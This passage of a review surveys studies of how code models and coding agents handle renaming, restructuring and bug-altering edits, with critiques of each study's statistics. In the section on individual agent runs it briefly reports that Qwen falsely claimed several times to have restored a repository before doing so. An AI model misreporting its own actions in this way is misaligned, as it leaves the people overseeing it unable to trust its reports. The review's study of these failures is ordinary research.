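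Some of this fall is automatic, as with the worst-case measure in *ReCode*, because a program counts only if the model gets all ten inputs right. If GPT-5.2's errors had been spread at random over the inputs, it would have got all ten right for only about 10% of the programs (0.796^10). It did so for 56%, so its errors cluster in particular programs. On the other 44%, it missed between four and five of the ten inputs on average, which suggests that it can't reliably follow those programs.

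Longer executions were also harder for most models. Pooled over all 14 models, accuracy was 59% when running the program involved at most one decision, such as an `if` test or another pass through a loop, and 34% when it involved more than 27. Gemini 3 Pro was again an exception, and its accuracy did not fall as the number of decisions grew.

### Why did GPT-5.2 fall so far?

Spiess and colleagues suggest that GPT-5 Nano may be a compressed version of a larger model and that compression made it less prone to overfitting. They did not test this, and it doesn't explain why Gemini 3 Pro held up.

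In another experiment in the same paper, some of the new inputs make a program crash, and the correct prediction is the exception it raises. GPT-5.2 named the right exception only 15% of the time with the standard CRUXEval prompt, which requires a literal value and doesn't mention exceptions. Adding an instruction and an example about exceptions raised its accuracy to 81%, so most of its failures came from following the original prompt too literally.

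The researchers then tried a combined prompt, which asked the model to consider exceptions and to track the type of every variable, on programs that run normally. This had almost no effect on Gemini 3 Pro or GPT-5 Nano. GPT-5.2's accuracy on the *original* programs with their *original* inputs fell from 99.1% to 76.2%. The paper discusses only the smaller fall over original and new inputs together, from 81% to 76%, and traces part of it to exceptions that the model wrongly predicted. Set beside the other results, the larger fall is striking:

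| What changed from the published question | GPT-5.2's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 99% |
| The program's structure | 76% |
| The names | 76% |
| The input | 80% |
| The instructions | 76% |

Accuracy was between 76% and 80% for every change the researchers made. This may be GPT-5.2's ordinary accuracy on the task under these settings, with the model doing better only on the exact questions in the published benchmark. Familiarity with CRUXEval, which has been public since 2024, would produce this pattern. If so, the 23-point drop is weak evidence that the model is sensitive to names or loops in particular.

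This doesn't prove that GPT-5.2 had memorised the answers. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 Nano could have seen the same public benchmark, and their scores fell much less. Their smaller drops aren't strong evidence against memorisation either, because a model that can work out nearly every answer would rarely depend on memorised ones.

The settings may explain why the ordinary level was as low as 76%. Spiess and colleagues used each company's default API settings and don't report how much hidden reasoning each model did before answering. Their prompt also told the models to write only the answer. If GPT-5 Nano did more reasoning by default than GPT-5.2, that could explain why the smaller model won. But limited reasoning can't explain the drop by itself, because it should have lowered accuracy on the original questions too. Familiarity, or something else that made the original questions easier, must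 also have contributed. Running the same test at several levels of reasoning, on functions written after the models' training, would help separate these explanations.

### A conflicting set of results

Orvalho and Kwiatkowska tested nine models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, on CRUXEval and on 479 contest programs from another benchmark, LiveCodeBench. For each type of edit, they made up to two versions of each program, each with a single edit. Their prompt asked the model to explain its reasoning in up to 1,000 tokens, and most models could try again after a wrong answer.

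In Orvalho and Kwiatkowska's study, GPT-5.2 scored 86.0% on the original CRUXEval programs and 87.0% after renaming, even though the new names were strings such as `uoWIfiQc`. Gemini 3 fell from 76.8% to 66.2%. Spiess and colleagues found the opposite: renaming hurt GPT-5.2 and not Gemini. The two studies' scores on the unedited benchmark also differ, by 13 points for one model and 22 for the other. Some difference between the experiments must explain this, perhaps the prompts, the five-minute time limit that Orvalho and Kwiatkowska imposed, the method of extracting answers or the exact model versions. Until someone finds the cause, neither study is a good basis for ranking the two models by robustness.

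The results on LiveCodeBench look even more dramatic:

| Edit | Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | SemCoder 7B | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.6% | 48.0% | 97.1% | 100.0% |
| Renaming | 76.6% | 62.4% | 98.5% | 68.1% |
| Mirrored comparison | 58.5% | 48.9% | 81.0% | 76.0% |
| If/else swap | 50.7% | 40.3% | 78.3% | 71.4% |
| `for` to `while` | 49.1% | 40.1% | 72.4% | 55.3% |
| Loop unrolling | 18.4% | 15.2% | 29.0% | 29.6% |

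Mirroring a comparison turns `x > 0` into `0 < x`. Loop unrolling ends the loop one or two iterations early and writes out the remaining iterations after it. Orvalho and Kwiatkowska conclude that even the best models depend heavily on the form of the code, with drops of up to 70 points.

The largest drops may be overstated. The percentages count distinct programs in the benchmark, but the results tables don't show how many programs each edit applied to. Loop unrolling, for example, can't be applied to a program without a loop. If such programs stay in the denominator, even a perfect model will get a low score.

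This appears to have happened. Under unrolling, each of the nine models keeps between 24% and 33% of its original score on LiveCodeBench, and between 25% and 32% on CRUXEval. If unrolling made programs harder to follow, a model that starts at 33% would probably lose a different share of its score than one that starts at 97%. A simpler explanation is that only about 30% of the LiveCodeBench programs had an unrolled version. Most of the 70-point drop would then come from how the results were counted. The same problem could inflate the smaller drops for the other structural edits, since not every program has an `else` branch or a `for` loop.

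The apparent gains from renaming may come from giving the model a second chance at each program. Renaming applies to almost any program, so most programs probably had two renamed versions, and a program may count as solved if the model succeeds on either one. If Qwen2.5-Coder had an independent 62.6% chance on each version, it would solve 86% of the programs (1 − 0.374²), which is more than the 76.6% it achieved.

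Neither problem explains Gemini 3's fall from 100% to 68.1% under renaming, because renaming applies almost everywhere and a second version could only help. This is the most worrying result in the paper, but it is hard to know how far to trust it, because Spiess and colleagues report 98.4% for Gemini 3 Pro on renamed CRUXEval programs.

Orvalho and Kwiatkowska also had programmers read the models' explanations for every correct prediction on the unedited LiveCodeBench programs. Among the smaller models, the programmers judged the reasoning flawed in 55% of Llama 3.2's correct predictions, 50% of Mistral's and 10% of Qwen2.5-Coder's, compared with 0.2% of those by GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.

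One example shows how a model's reasoning can depend on a variable name. A function starts with a set containing one number, adds more until the set has `n` members, then returns their sum. For `n = 1`, the loop never runs and the answer is 1. SemCoder traced this correctly. Qwen2.5-Coder predicted that the loop would run once and answered 3, but corrected itself when told it was wrong. Both models failed after the set was renamed from `arr` to `eAJMfVcq`.

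GPT-5.2's near-perfect explanations fit the idea that reasoning matters. In the experiment by Spiess and colleagues, where it had to answer without writing out any working, renaming lowered its score by 23 points. Renaming did not lower its score in the second experiment, where it wrote out its working, but that experiment also allowed retries and may have counted two versions, so the comparison is only suggestive.

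### Generated code can improve on average and still lose correct answers

Output prediction requires only one short answer, but when a model generates something longer, an edit can break one part of the result and fix another. *Robustness of LLM-Generated SystemVerilog Assertions to Semantics-Preserving RTL Transformations* (Aditi, 2026) measured both effects in hardware design.

SystemVerilog is a language for describing digital circuits. Engineers add assertions to a design, which are formal statements that a tool can check, such as "when `b` is true and `a` is false, `x` takes the value `z`". Here is the kind of code from which the models had to write assertions:

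```systemverilog
if (a) begin
  x = y;
end else if (b) begin
  x = z;
end
```

The assertion for the second assignment must include both conditions, `!a && b`. A model that writes only `b` fails to account for the first branch taking precedence.

Aditi gave two open models, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, 40 short descriptions of circuits with 295 assignments in total, and asked for one assertion per assignment. A program checked whether each assertion's condition was logically equivalent to the correct one by trying every combination of true and false values. Only the circuit description in the prompt changed. The models always chose the most likely next token, so random sampling can't explain the flips.

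| Edit | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse the order of conditions joined by "and" or "or" | −2.9 points | +5.0 points |
| Rename identifiers to `id_000`, `id_001` and so on | −1.0 | +9.8 |
| Add redundant parentheses | −11.2 | −4.1 |

DeepSeek's accuracy rose from 53.9% to 63.7% after renaming, but 19.5% of the assertions it had got right were now wrong. The published percentages correspond to these counts:

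| | Right after renaming | Wrong after renaming |
|---|---|---|
| **Right before** | 128 | 31 |
| **Wrong before** | 60 | 76 |

The model gained 60 correct assertions and lost 31, so the result flipped for 91 of the 295 assignments, or 31%. Across the six combinations of model and edit, between 9.7% and 27.0% of the originally correct assertions became wrong. An engineer who regenerated the assertions after tidying the names could lose a correct check without noticing, even if the new set was better overall.

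Some of these losses may have little to do with logic. Aditi reviewed 30 cases where the answer went from right to wrong and found missing conditions, reversed branches and garbled logical expressions, but also violations of the required output format. The scorer rejects an answer that covers two assignments in one assertion, even if the combined statement is true. The study also covers only compressed versions of two fairly small models, and Aditi explicitly declines to conclude that the models don't understand the circuits.

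### Testing coding agents

A coding agent can test and correct its own patch, so it doesn't have to get everything right in one pass. But it also has many more chances to go wrong, because each step depends on what it found in earlier ones.

In *A Jagged Frontier*, Mahmud and colleagues tested agents on 54 real issues (bug reports and feature requests). Of these, 28 came from SWE-bench Verified and 26 from SWE-bench Pro, two standard collections of repository tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 had already resolved each issue at least once.

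Each agent combined one of four models with one of two scaffolds, the programs that connect a model to its tools. The models were Claude Opus 4.5, Kimi K2.5, MiniMax M2.5 and Qwen 3.6-27B. The first scaffold, mini-SWE agent, gives the model a command line and a single growing record of the conversation. The second, OpenCode, adds dedicated tools for searching, reading and editing, and can hand work to subordinate agents. Four models, two scaffolds and two benchmarks make 16 configurations.

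The researchers' tool edits a repository by picking three of its 14 types of edit at random. For each type, it chooses some files at random, adds the files that the known correct fix changes, and edits 70% of the suitable places in each file. In a typical case, the edits target about 7% of the lines of code. Some look like ordinary refactoring, such as reordering operands, but others are odd, such as putting `not not` in front of a condition or wrapping a block in an `if` that is always true.

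Two types of edit add decoys by copying a method name or a piece of text from the issue description into dead code elsewhere in the repository, where an agent may find it when searching for that term. The researchers limited each decoy to ten files because, with more, the agents often noticed that something was wrong and restored the original repository, removing the edits being tested.

For each issue, as mentioned earlier, the comparison is between 20 attempts at the original repository and one at each of 20 edited versions. Making fewer versions and trying each of them several times would give a less precise average. Let R be the total number of attempts on edited versions and K the number of attempts per version. Let σ² measure how much the difficulty varies between versions, and ν how much the result varies by chance on a single version. The variance of the estimated success rate is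 then:

Variance = (Kσ² + ν) / R

For a fixed R, this is smallest when K is 1. Suppose the average success rate is 70%, with σ² = 0.04 and ν = 0.17. Twenty versions with one attempt each give a standard error of about 10 points. Four versions with five attempts each give about 14 points, because the four versions might happen to be unusually easy or hard.

Even so, the experiment needed more than 17,000 agent runs (54 issues × 40 attempts × 8 combinations of model and scaffold).

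### Small average losses

Success rates fell in 13 of the 16 configurations, usually by a small amount, and the drop was statistically significant in six. The largest drops were 6.7 points for Opus with mini-SWE agent on SWE-bench Pro and 5.5 points for Qwen with OpenCode on SWE-bench Verified. Success rates rose by less than one point in each of the other three configurations.

| | mini-SWE agent | OpenCode |
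|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, success before edits | 89.05% | 81.20% |
| SWE-bench Verified, average drop | 1.34 points | 1.88 points |
| SWE-bench Pro, success before edits | 76.35% | 79.33% |
| SWE-bench Pro, average drop | 1.88 points | 3.65 points |

The simpler scaffold lost less on both benchmarks, regardless of which scaffold scored higher before the edits. Mini-SWE agent's average loss on SWE-bench Pro came mostly from Opus, which lost 6.7 points. The other three models must have lost only about 0.3 points on average.

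No model was the most robust everywhere. On SWE-bench Verified, Qwen lost 0.2 points with one scaffold and 5.5 with the other, while MiniMax lost 2.7 and 0.5. Mahmud and colleagues conclude that robustness is a property of the combination of model, scaffold and task. This is plausible, but the data support it less firmly than the paper suggests. Most of the drops are small enough that chance would change the rankings somewhat. If the variance between attempts on one issue averages 0.1 (p(1 − p) for a success rate p of about 89%), each average drop has a margin of error of nearly 4 points. A drop can also be statistically significant in one configuration and not in another even if the two drops don't differ significantly from each other.

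The paper also reports that the damage is concentrated in a few issues, with three accounting for about two thirds of the 6.7-point drop. But these three were picked out afterwards as the worst results, and some issues would look bad by chance in any experiment of this size. Of 432 comparisons on single issues, only 14 were statistically significant, fewer than the 22 that 95% intervals would produce by chance if they were exact. Intervals of this kind tend to be too wide, so the true expectation is lower than 22. Some of the changes were improvements, including one of 55 points. The overall direction is more convincing, since success fell in 144 comparisons, rose in 79 and did not change in the rest.

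The margins of error account for the agents' randomness on these 54 issues, but not for how much the effect might differ on other issues.

### Extra work, even when the agent succeeds

The edits affected cost more consistently than success rates. Mahmud and colleagues compared only runs in which the agent resolved the issue, so that long failed runs couldn't distort the result. On SWE-bench Verified, cost rose in all eight configurations, by between 4.0% and 22.9%. On SWE-bench Pro, it rose by 8.8% to 12.6% with OpenCode and hardly changed with mini-SWE agent.

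The number of steps rose less than the cost did, and by at most 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified. In most configurations, the agents read more text at each step. Some of this extra reading is unavoidable because many of the edits make files longer, so part of the extra cost is not evidence that the edits confused the agents.

By contrast, Opus with mini-SWE agent took about 20% fewer steps in the edited repositories on SWE-bench Verified, but it wrote more than twice as much at each step, and the total cost rose by 4.0%.

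### What went wrong in individual runs

The researchers read 20 runs, mostly chosen because something unusual had happened in them. These runs show what can go wrong, but not how often.

In one run, Opus searched for a keyword from the issue, and the decoys in the results misled it. It failed to find the right code rather than to understand it, and a human programmer using the same search would have had to sort through the same decoys.

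Kimi made a more revealing mistake when a test failed after its change. The edits had split a piece of text in the tested code in two. Kimi attributed the failure to this harmless split rather than to its own patch, and submitted the patch, which was incorrect.

Other agents spent effort on the edits themselves. Opus worked out that the complicated conditions were always true and simplified them in its patch, which made the patch larger and riskier. In one run, MiniMax avoided the edited core files and looked for information elsewhere. In another, it checked the project's history, found that the latest commit had introduced the strange code, and reverted it. It then worked on the original repository, so runs like this reduce the measured effect of the edits. Qwen also restored a repository, but only after falsely claiming several times that it had done so.

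Some of the variation came from a contradictory issue description rather than from the edits. The requested change would break a test that the agent was told not to alter, and Opus, Kimi and Qwen all kept trying to satisfy both instructions without success. Failures on such an issue are poor evidence about robustness because the agent has to guess what the task is, whereas rewriting the code leaves the task unchanged.

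### A study that found no significant loss

In a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Are AI Agents for Code Robust to Metamorphic Transformations?*, Drăgoi (2026) reached a more reassuring conclusion. Drăgoi tested two commercial agents, Claude Code (with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5) and Codex (with GPT-5.1-codex), on 25 tasks from two Java projects.

Each task came in four versions. The first was the original, and the second had about 900 renamed classes, methods and variables. The third also had restructured control flow, and the fourth also had reordered methods within each class. Another language model suggested the new names, which were meant to be plausible and close in meaning to the old ones. Each agent attempted each version ten times.

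| Change in average score | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Renaming | +2.6 points | −0.3 points |
| Renaming and control flow | +1.6 | +1.3 |
| Renaming, control flow and method order | +2.1 | +0.1 |

None of these changes was statistically significant. Repeated runs of the same task under the same conditions varied more, with a standard deviation of 3.6 points for Claude Code and 10.6 for Codex. In a separate rank-based test, Claude Code did significantly *better* with all three kinds of edit than with none. Drăgoi suggests that unfamiliar code made the agent read more and rely less on memory. Both agents seemed to read about 15% more lines in the fully edited version, but the increase was not significant for Codex, and for Claude Code it was barely significant and based on only 13 tasks.

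Drăgoi also tested whether the scores were equivalent, meaning within 2.5 points of the original, because failing to find a difference doesn't show that there is none. They were equivalent for 19 of 25 tasks with Claude Code and 13 of 24 with Codex. Scores on the other tasks varied too much to tell.

The thesis shows that the edits didn't lead the agents to break the projects more often, but it can't rule out that the agents resolved fewer issues. Its score is the percentage of tests that pass, and most tasks had between 100 and 400 tests, many of which passed before the agent did anything. If only two of 200 tests check the requested change, an agent that always makes the change correctly scores 100%, while one that never does can still score 99%, and the two would count as equivalent. Mahmud and colleagues counted a run that didn't make the change correctly as a failure, which makes their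 measure much better at detecting when the edits stop an agent from resolving an issue.

The edits were also milder. They used new names that still made sense, added no decoys, and renamed things only in files close to the known solution, so the agents could still see familiar code elsewhere.

### Do tests and search protect agents?

Drăgoi argues that agents are more robust than models working alone because they can explore the repository, run tests and fix their mistakes. There is good reason to expect this, since a model that misreads a renamed variable in an output-prediction test gets the answer wrong, while an agent that makes the same mistake may see a test fail and look again. An agent can also run a piece of code to find out what it does, and renaming variables doesn't change the result.

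But comparing agents with output prediction doesn't show that tools explain the difference, because the tasks are very different. Models that repair a program in one pass are a closer comparison. Drăgoi cites work by de Koning and colleagues in which seven such models all did worse on edited programs, with losses between 4.1% for GPT-4o and 16.0% for Llama 3.1. Most of the losses that Mahmud and colleagues found for agents were smaller, but the agents also used newer and stronger models, as Drăgoi acknowledges.

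OpenCode has more tools than mini-SWE agent, but its performance fell more under the edits, so adding tools doesn't necessarily add protection. This doesn't show that searching files and running tests are useless, since both scaffolds can do these things. These abilities did fail in individual runs, when Opus's search returned decoys and when Kimi explained away a failed test.

Neither agent study directly compared how the same model handles the same edited repositories when it can run tests and when it can't. If running tests protects the agent, the edits should hurt performance more when it can't run tests.

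## Do models notice edits that change what a program does?

A model that ignores the code is perfectly robust to edits that keep a program's meaning, so robustness alone can't show that a model follows the program's logic. The simplest fix is to also make edits that change the meaning of the same programs, then compare how often the model's answers change after each kind of edit.

Nguyen and colleagues did this in 2024 with the EMPICA framework. They tested DeepSeek-Coder, Code Llama, MagicCoder and GPT-3.5. Each model first wrote Java and Python solutions to the 164 HumanEval problems, then answered questions about its own programs, so its mistakes couldn't be due to unfamiliar code. The edits that preserved a program's meaning were renaming variables, reordering parameters, swapping if/else branches and turning `for` loops into `while` loops. The edits that changed it were the four described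 earlier, such as negating a condition or deleting an `if`.

| Answers that stayed the same | After preserving edits | After changing edits | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries (similarity of meaning) | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Method names, Java | 62% | 46% | 16 points |
| Method names, Python | 48% | 41% | 7 points |
| Output predictions | 64% | 53% | 11 points |

Taken alone, the last row's sensitivity of 47% suggests that the models noticed almost half of the changes. But their predictions also changed after 36% of the *harmless* edits. Only the difference between these rates, 11 points, can be a response to changed behaviour. In terms of the earlier formulas:

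Gap = Robustness + Sensitivity − 1

A model that never changes its answer and one that answers at random both have a gap of 0. For output prediction, the gaps ranged from 4 points for Code Llama on Python to 17 for DeepSeek-Coder on Java.

In the single-edit tests, DeepSeek-Coder changed its predicted output about as often after a renaming as after a negated condition. It did so in 38% of the Java cases for both edits, and in 49% and 50% of the Python cases, respectively. Versions of the model with 1.3, 6.7 and 33 billion parameters had similar robustness and sensitivity.

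### How much does the small gap prove?

The summary scores are weak evidence because they compare vectors that represent whole texts, and "checks whether a number is prime" has almost the same words and topic as "checks whether a number is not prime". Two accurate summaries could therefore score close to 0.9 even though they contradict each other.

In one example, Nguyen and colleagues negated both conditions in a function that tests for prime numbers, so that it returned false for every number from 2 upwards, but Code Llama's summary hardly changed. In another, they removed the check from a method called `belowZero`, which then returned true for any non-empty list. Phi-2, a small model, still wrote that the method returned true if the sum was below zero. The method's name was among the words that contributed to this answer, according to a tool that estimates the contribution of each input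 token.

The output-prediction scores have a different problem. A changed program can return the same value as the original, and a model that predicts both values correctly then gets no credit for sensitivity. If an edit changes the output on 70% of the test inputs, a perfect model's sensitivity is only 70%. Nguyen and colleagues don't report how often their edits change the output. Some edited programs may have no output, because deleting the line that defines a variable can make the code crash or fail to compile.

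This undermines one of their conclusions, that the models are better at robustness than at sensitivity. A perfect model would score 100% on robustness but some unknown lower figure on sensitivity, so the scores of 64% and 47% aren't comparable. Still, the models changed over a third of their predictions after edits that could never change the output, and this failure doesn't depend on how many of the meaning-changing edits had a visible effect. A better test would run each edited program and compare the prediction with the real result, or require correct answers on both the original and the edited program, as some tests do with vulnerable and repaired functions.

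### When the next line has to change

With code completion, researchers can run unit tests to check whether the finished program works, which avoids the difficulty of comparing two texts. *Do Large Code Models Understand Programming Concepts?* (Hooda, Christodorescu and colleagues, 2024) uses code completion in a method called Counterfactual Analysis for Programming Concept Predicates (CACP).

Their cleverest edit is the if/else swap. It preserves the meaning of a complete program, but they cut the program off just after the condition and ask the model to write the rest. The model sees a changed condition and must put different code under it. One of their examples finds the path with the largest sum through a triangle of numbers, by repeatedly adding the larger of two neighbours:

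```python
# The original prompt ends with this condition
if tri[i+1][j] > tri[i+1][j+1]:
    tri[i][j] += tri[i+1][j]       # correct next line

# The edited prompt ends with this condition
if tri[i+1][j] <= tri[i+1][j+1]:
    tri[i][j] += tri[i+1][j+1]     # correct next line
```

StarCoder, an open code model, wrote the same two branches both times. In the edited version, it therefore added the smaller number.

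CACP has four other edits. One renames variables to random five-letter strings, and another shuffles the existing names among the variables. A third swaps two independent statements. The last gives a reused variable a new name from its second assignment onwards. For these edits, the researchers removed the final quarter of the program and used the rest as the prompt.

Let A be 1 if the completed program passes its tests and 0 if it fails. The effect of an edit on one problem is:

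Mutation effect = |A(edited) − A(original)|

The average over all problems counts flips in both directions, like the Robust Relative measure in *ReCode*. But Hooda and colleagues discard problems that the model fails both before and after the edit, which raises the percentage. In the earlier example with 30 flips among 100 questions, the model answered 15 questions wrong both times, so the percentage would be 30/85, or about 35%.

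The table gives the lowest and highest average effect among ten models, which were StarCoder and several sizes of Llama 2, Code Llama and PaLM 2.

| Edit | HumanEval and MBPP | Contest problems |
|---|---|---|
| Random names | 12–25% | 13–29% |
| Shuffled names | 15–29% | 16–25% |
| If/else swap | 16–25% | 26–33% |
| Swap of independent statements | 5–13% | 5–13% |
| New name from second assignment | 5–22% | 18–34% |

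The figure of 5–22% in the last row rests on only 22 programs.

Chance may have contributed to these effects. The paper describes the models' answers as deterministic, but also averages ten completions per problem. If the completions varied and a model solved a problem half the time, its success rates on two sets of ten attempts would differ by about 18 percentage points on average, even with identical prompts. Swapping independent statements gives a rough idea of how much results vary by chance, since the same continuation remains correct. The if/else swap had a clearly larger effect, especially on contest problems, but it also changed how much code the model had left to write.

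Larger models were less affected by new names, but not always by the if/else swap. On contest problems, the effect of random names fell from 29% for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 to 17% for the 70-billion-parameter version. The effect of the if/else swap stayed at 29–30% for Llama 2 and rose from 27% to 32% between the smallest and largest versions of Code Llama. The larger models also solved more of the original problems, so the scores for different model sizes are based on somewhat different sets of problems.

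Hooda and colleagues then looked for a link between StarCoder's failures and its training data. They counted how often each comparison operator appeared in that data and measured how much the success rate fell when the if/else swap replaced an operator with its opposite.

| Common and rare operator | How many times as common | Loss when the rare one replaces the common one | Loss in the other direction |
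|---|---|---|---|
| `==` and `!=` | 3.9 | 13.2% | 7.4% |
| `>` and `<=` | 3.8 | 16.9% | 1.5% |
| `<` and `>=` | 2.2 | 5.0% | 0% |

In all three pairs, StarCoder lost more when the edit introduced the rarer operator. We would expect this if the model relied on a shortcut that links familiar conditions to familiar branches. But there are only three pairs, and programmers may use the rarer operators in harder code, so the counts don't establish the cause.

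### When the familiar continuation is wrong

Other researchers have made the conflict between familiar code and correct code much sharper. Miceli-Barone, Barez and colleagues (2023), in *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail*, added one line that exchanges two of Python's built-in functions:

```python
len, print = print, len

def print_len(x):
    "Print the length of x"
```

The first line swaps the meanings of `len` and `print`, so the function must call `len(print(x))` where programmers would normally write `print(len(x))`.

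The researchers took 1,000 functions from GitHub, swapped two built-ins before each, and made one version of the body that followed the swap and one that ignored it. They checked which version a model rated as more probable. Every model they tested, including versions of GPT-3, Codex and CodeGen, preferred the version that ignored the swap every time.

The researchers couldn't read probabilities from the newer chat models, so they showed each model both programs and asked it to choose the correct one. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 chose correctly less than 4% of the time, and two Claude models 10–18% of the time. Guessing would have given 50%, so the models could evidently tell the two programs apart and consistently picked the familiar one.

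The paper's title overstates its results. Larger models in the OPT and text-based GPT-3 families preferred the wrong body more strongly, but the CodeGen family showed almost no trend, and Codex improved with size, though there were only two sizes to compare. The score of zero also doesn't show whether a model noticed the swap at all. A model that gave the swapped meaning a 10% chance at each call would still prefer the wrong body every time, and would score the same as a model that ignored the swap completely.

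Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, changed a rule of the language instead. They invented a language, ThonPy, that is identical to Python except that it numbers list positions from 1, so `[10, 20, 30][1]` is 10 rather than 20. The models had to write or evaluate HumanEval programs under the new rule. The paper's 11 tasks with altered rules also included addition in base 9 and chess with the knights and bishops swapped.

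A model might fail such a test because it didn't understand the instruction, so Wu and colleagues added a comprehension check. For ThonPy, the check asked about very simple list indexing. Across the 11 tasks, GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and PaLM-2 usually did better than chance under the altered rules, but consistently worse than under the normal ones. The researchers conclude that the models had some general ability but also relied on procedures tied to the usual conditions.

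This reasoning holds only if the two versions of a task are about equally hard, which is doubtful for ThonPy. If `range` keeps its usual meaning, the common loop `for i in range(len(xs))` starts at 0, which is no longer a valid position. An experienced Python programmer would also make more mistakes in ThonPy. Researchers have kept using the idea. For example, *On the Eligibility of LLMs for Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025) pairs output-prediction questions with copies in which indexing starts at 1.

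### Completing code that already contains a bug

Programmers rarely swap `len` and `print`, but they often ask for help with unfinished code that contains a mistake. Dinh, Zhao and colleagues (2023) built two benchmarks for this situation in *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs*. For the first, they reversed one operator in a HumanEval solution, confirmed that the altered program failed a test, and cut it off after the altered line. This gave 1,896 prompts. They built the second from pairs of contest submissions by the same person, one rejected and one accepted, keeping only pairs whose first halves differed slightly.

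| Code given to the model | CodeGen-2B, HumanEval | CodeGen-2B, contests | InCoder-6B, HumanEval | InCoder-6B, contests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct beginning | 54.9% | 37.8% | 50.6% | 32.3% |
| Beginning with a bug | 3.1% | 4.3% | 1.0% | 1.8% |
| No partial solution | 9.3% | 8.6% | 6.9% | 6.4% |

The models did worse with a slightly wrong beginning than with none, so they would have done better to ignore the code.

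One of the examples is a function that should return true if an account balance ever falls below zero. The altered code subtracts each deposit instead of adding it:

```python
balance = 0
for op in operations:
    balance -= op    # the original has +=
```

A model can't go back and correct the edited line, but it can still finish the function correctly. Because the edit reverses the sign of `balance`, the next line should be `if balance > 0` instead of the original `if balance < 0`. CodeGen did change its usual continuation, but the new code still failed the tests.

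Not every prompt lets a model work around the bug so easily, so the scores may understate how well the models notice bugs. The test gives no credit for pointing out the mistake, which would help a programmer more than compensating for it.

Dinh and colleagues also tried repairing the partial code before it was completed. They used a language model to find the line whose tokens were least probable relative to the model's top alternatives, and had another model rewrite that line. This raised CodeGen's score from 3.1% to 24.9% on HumanEval, but only from 4.3% to 7.2% on the contest problems. The HumanEval result suggests that a model's probabilities can help locate a bug even when its completions fail to deal with it.

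*LLMs are Bug Replicators* (2025) tested seven models, including GPT-4 and GPT-4o, on a related task: completing bug-prone code from real projects. GPT-4 was right 12.3% of the time on this code, compared with 29.9% on ordinary code. Of the bugs the models wrote, 44% were identical to bugs developers had once made. The models may have reproduced faulty versions they had seen in training.

### Summaries of mutated code

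GPT-4o is the newest model named in these completion experiments, but a study from February 2026 allows a comparison with a later model. In *Using Mutation-Analysis to Examine an LLM's Ability to Summarize Code*, Khatib, Vasilescu and colleagues (2026) asked a model to explain a program in plain English, made a small change to the program's behaviour, and asked again in a fresh session. The model passed if a person could identify the change from the two explanations alone. This method avoids the weakness of the similarity scores in EMPICA, because a human reader will notice a single decisive word.

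The first experiment tested GPT-4 on 324 altered versions of 12 Python programs. Two researchers judged the results independently and agreed on 96.6% of them. GPT-4 succeeded on 76.5% of the changes to single functions, 33.3% of those to single classes, 28.4% of those to programs with several classes, and 17.3% of those to programs that also ran several threads at once.

In some of the failures, GPT-4 described the code incorrectly. After the researchers changed a function to return the last element of a heap instead of the first, GPT-4 still wrote that it returned the smallest element. When they deleted the line that advances an index in merge sort, GPT-4's explanation still included that step. Another function printed the contents of a shopping cart after the label "Wallet: ", and GPT-4 wrote that it printed wallet balances. These explanations describe what such code usually does, or what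 its labels suggest.

In other cases, both explanations were correct but too vague to reveal the change. Khatib and colleagues describe both kinds of failure but count them together, which makes the steep fall in performance on more complex programs hard to interpret. Those programs were also longer, and a general explanation of a long program leaves out more details. GPT-4 might have answered correctly if asked about the altered line.

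The second experiment tested GPT-4 on 50 programs written by people, with three changes to each. The third repeated this test with GPT-5.2.

| Type of change | GPT-4 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Statement removed, repeated or moved | 46% | 76% |
| Operator changed | 44% | 88% |
| Constant or parameter changed | 58% | 92% |
| All | 49.3% | 85.3% |

The paper attributes this large improvement to 14 months of development, but the two models came out about 25 months apart, in November 2023 and December 2025.

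In more than 48% of the cases it passed, GPT-5.2 went beyond describing the change and called the altered code a bug or said what the code should have been. That would be useful in a code review. How the model found the change is unclear, because it could have compared the code with a familiar algorithm and reported the difference. This strategy works well for single functions, which made up most of the programs. Khatib and colleagues did not test GPT-5.2 on the larger programs that gave GPT-4 the most trouble.

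Their test also has no comparison set of edits that leave the program's behavior unchanged. A model that wrote longer explanations would reveal more changes even if it followed the program's logic no better, so some of GPT-5.2's gain may come from more detailed explanations.

### Telling equivalent programs from changed ones

Software testers have a practical reason to distinguish edits that change a program's behavior from edits that don't. In mutation testing, a tool makes slightly altered copies of a program, called mutants, to check whether the test suite catches the changes. Some mutants are equivalent, meaning they behave like the original, so no test can catch them. Estimates of their share range from 4% to 39%. Testers would like to remove these mutants automatically because they make a good test suite look incomplete.

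*Large Language Models for Multi-Lingual Equivalent Mutant Detection* (Shu, Tian and colleagues, July 2026) tested 13 models using 3,302 pairs of Java methods and 1,088 pairs of C functions. Some models were asked directly whether the two versions in a pair were equivalent. Others were first trained on about half of the pairs. All were scored on the other half.

The paper's main measure is the average of two F1-scores, one for equivalent pairs and one for non-equivalent pairs. An F1-score combines precision (the share of pairs given a label that actually belong to it) with recall (the share of pairs belonging to a label that were given it). Without training on this task, GPT-4 scored 53.6% on Java and 19.4% on C. Among models trained on a single language, UniXCoder scored highest on Java (86.6%) and CodeT5+ scored highest on C (91.6%). Training on both languages raised the top scores slightly,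 to 87.6% on Java and 92.8% on C.

GPT-4's two scores suggest that it found C much harder, but the underlying counts, worked out from the published precision and recall, show otherwise:

| Model | Equivalent pairs identified | Non-equivalent pairs identified |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, Java | 23 of 249 (9%) | 1,377 of 1,401 (98%) |
| GPT-4, C | 23 of 453 (5%) | 89 of 91 (98%) |
| UniXCoder after training, Java | 160 of 249 (64%) | 1,392 of 1,401 (99%) |
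| CodeT5+ after training, C | 438 of 453 (97%) | 80 of 91 (88%) |

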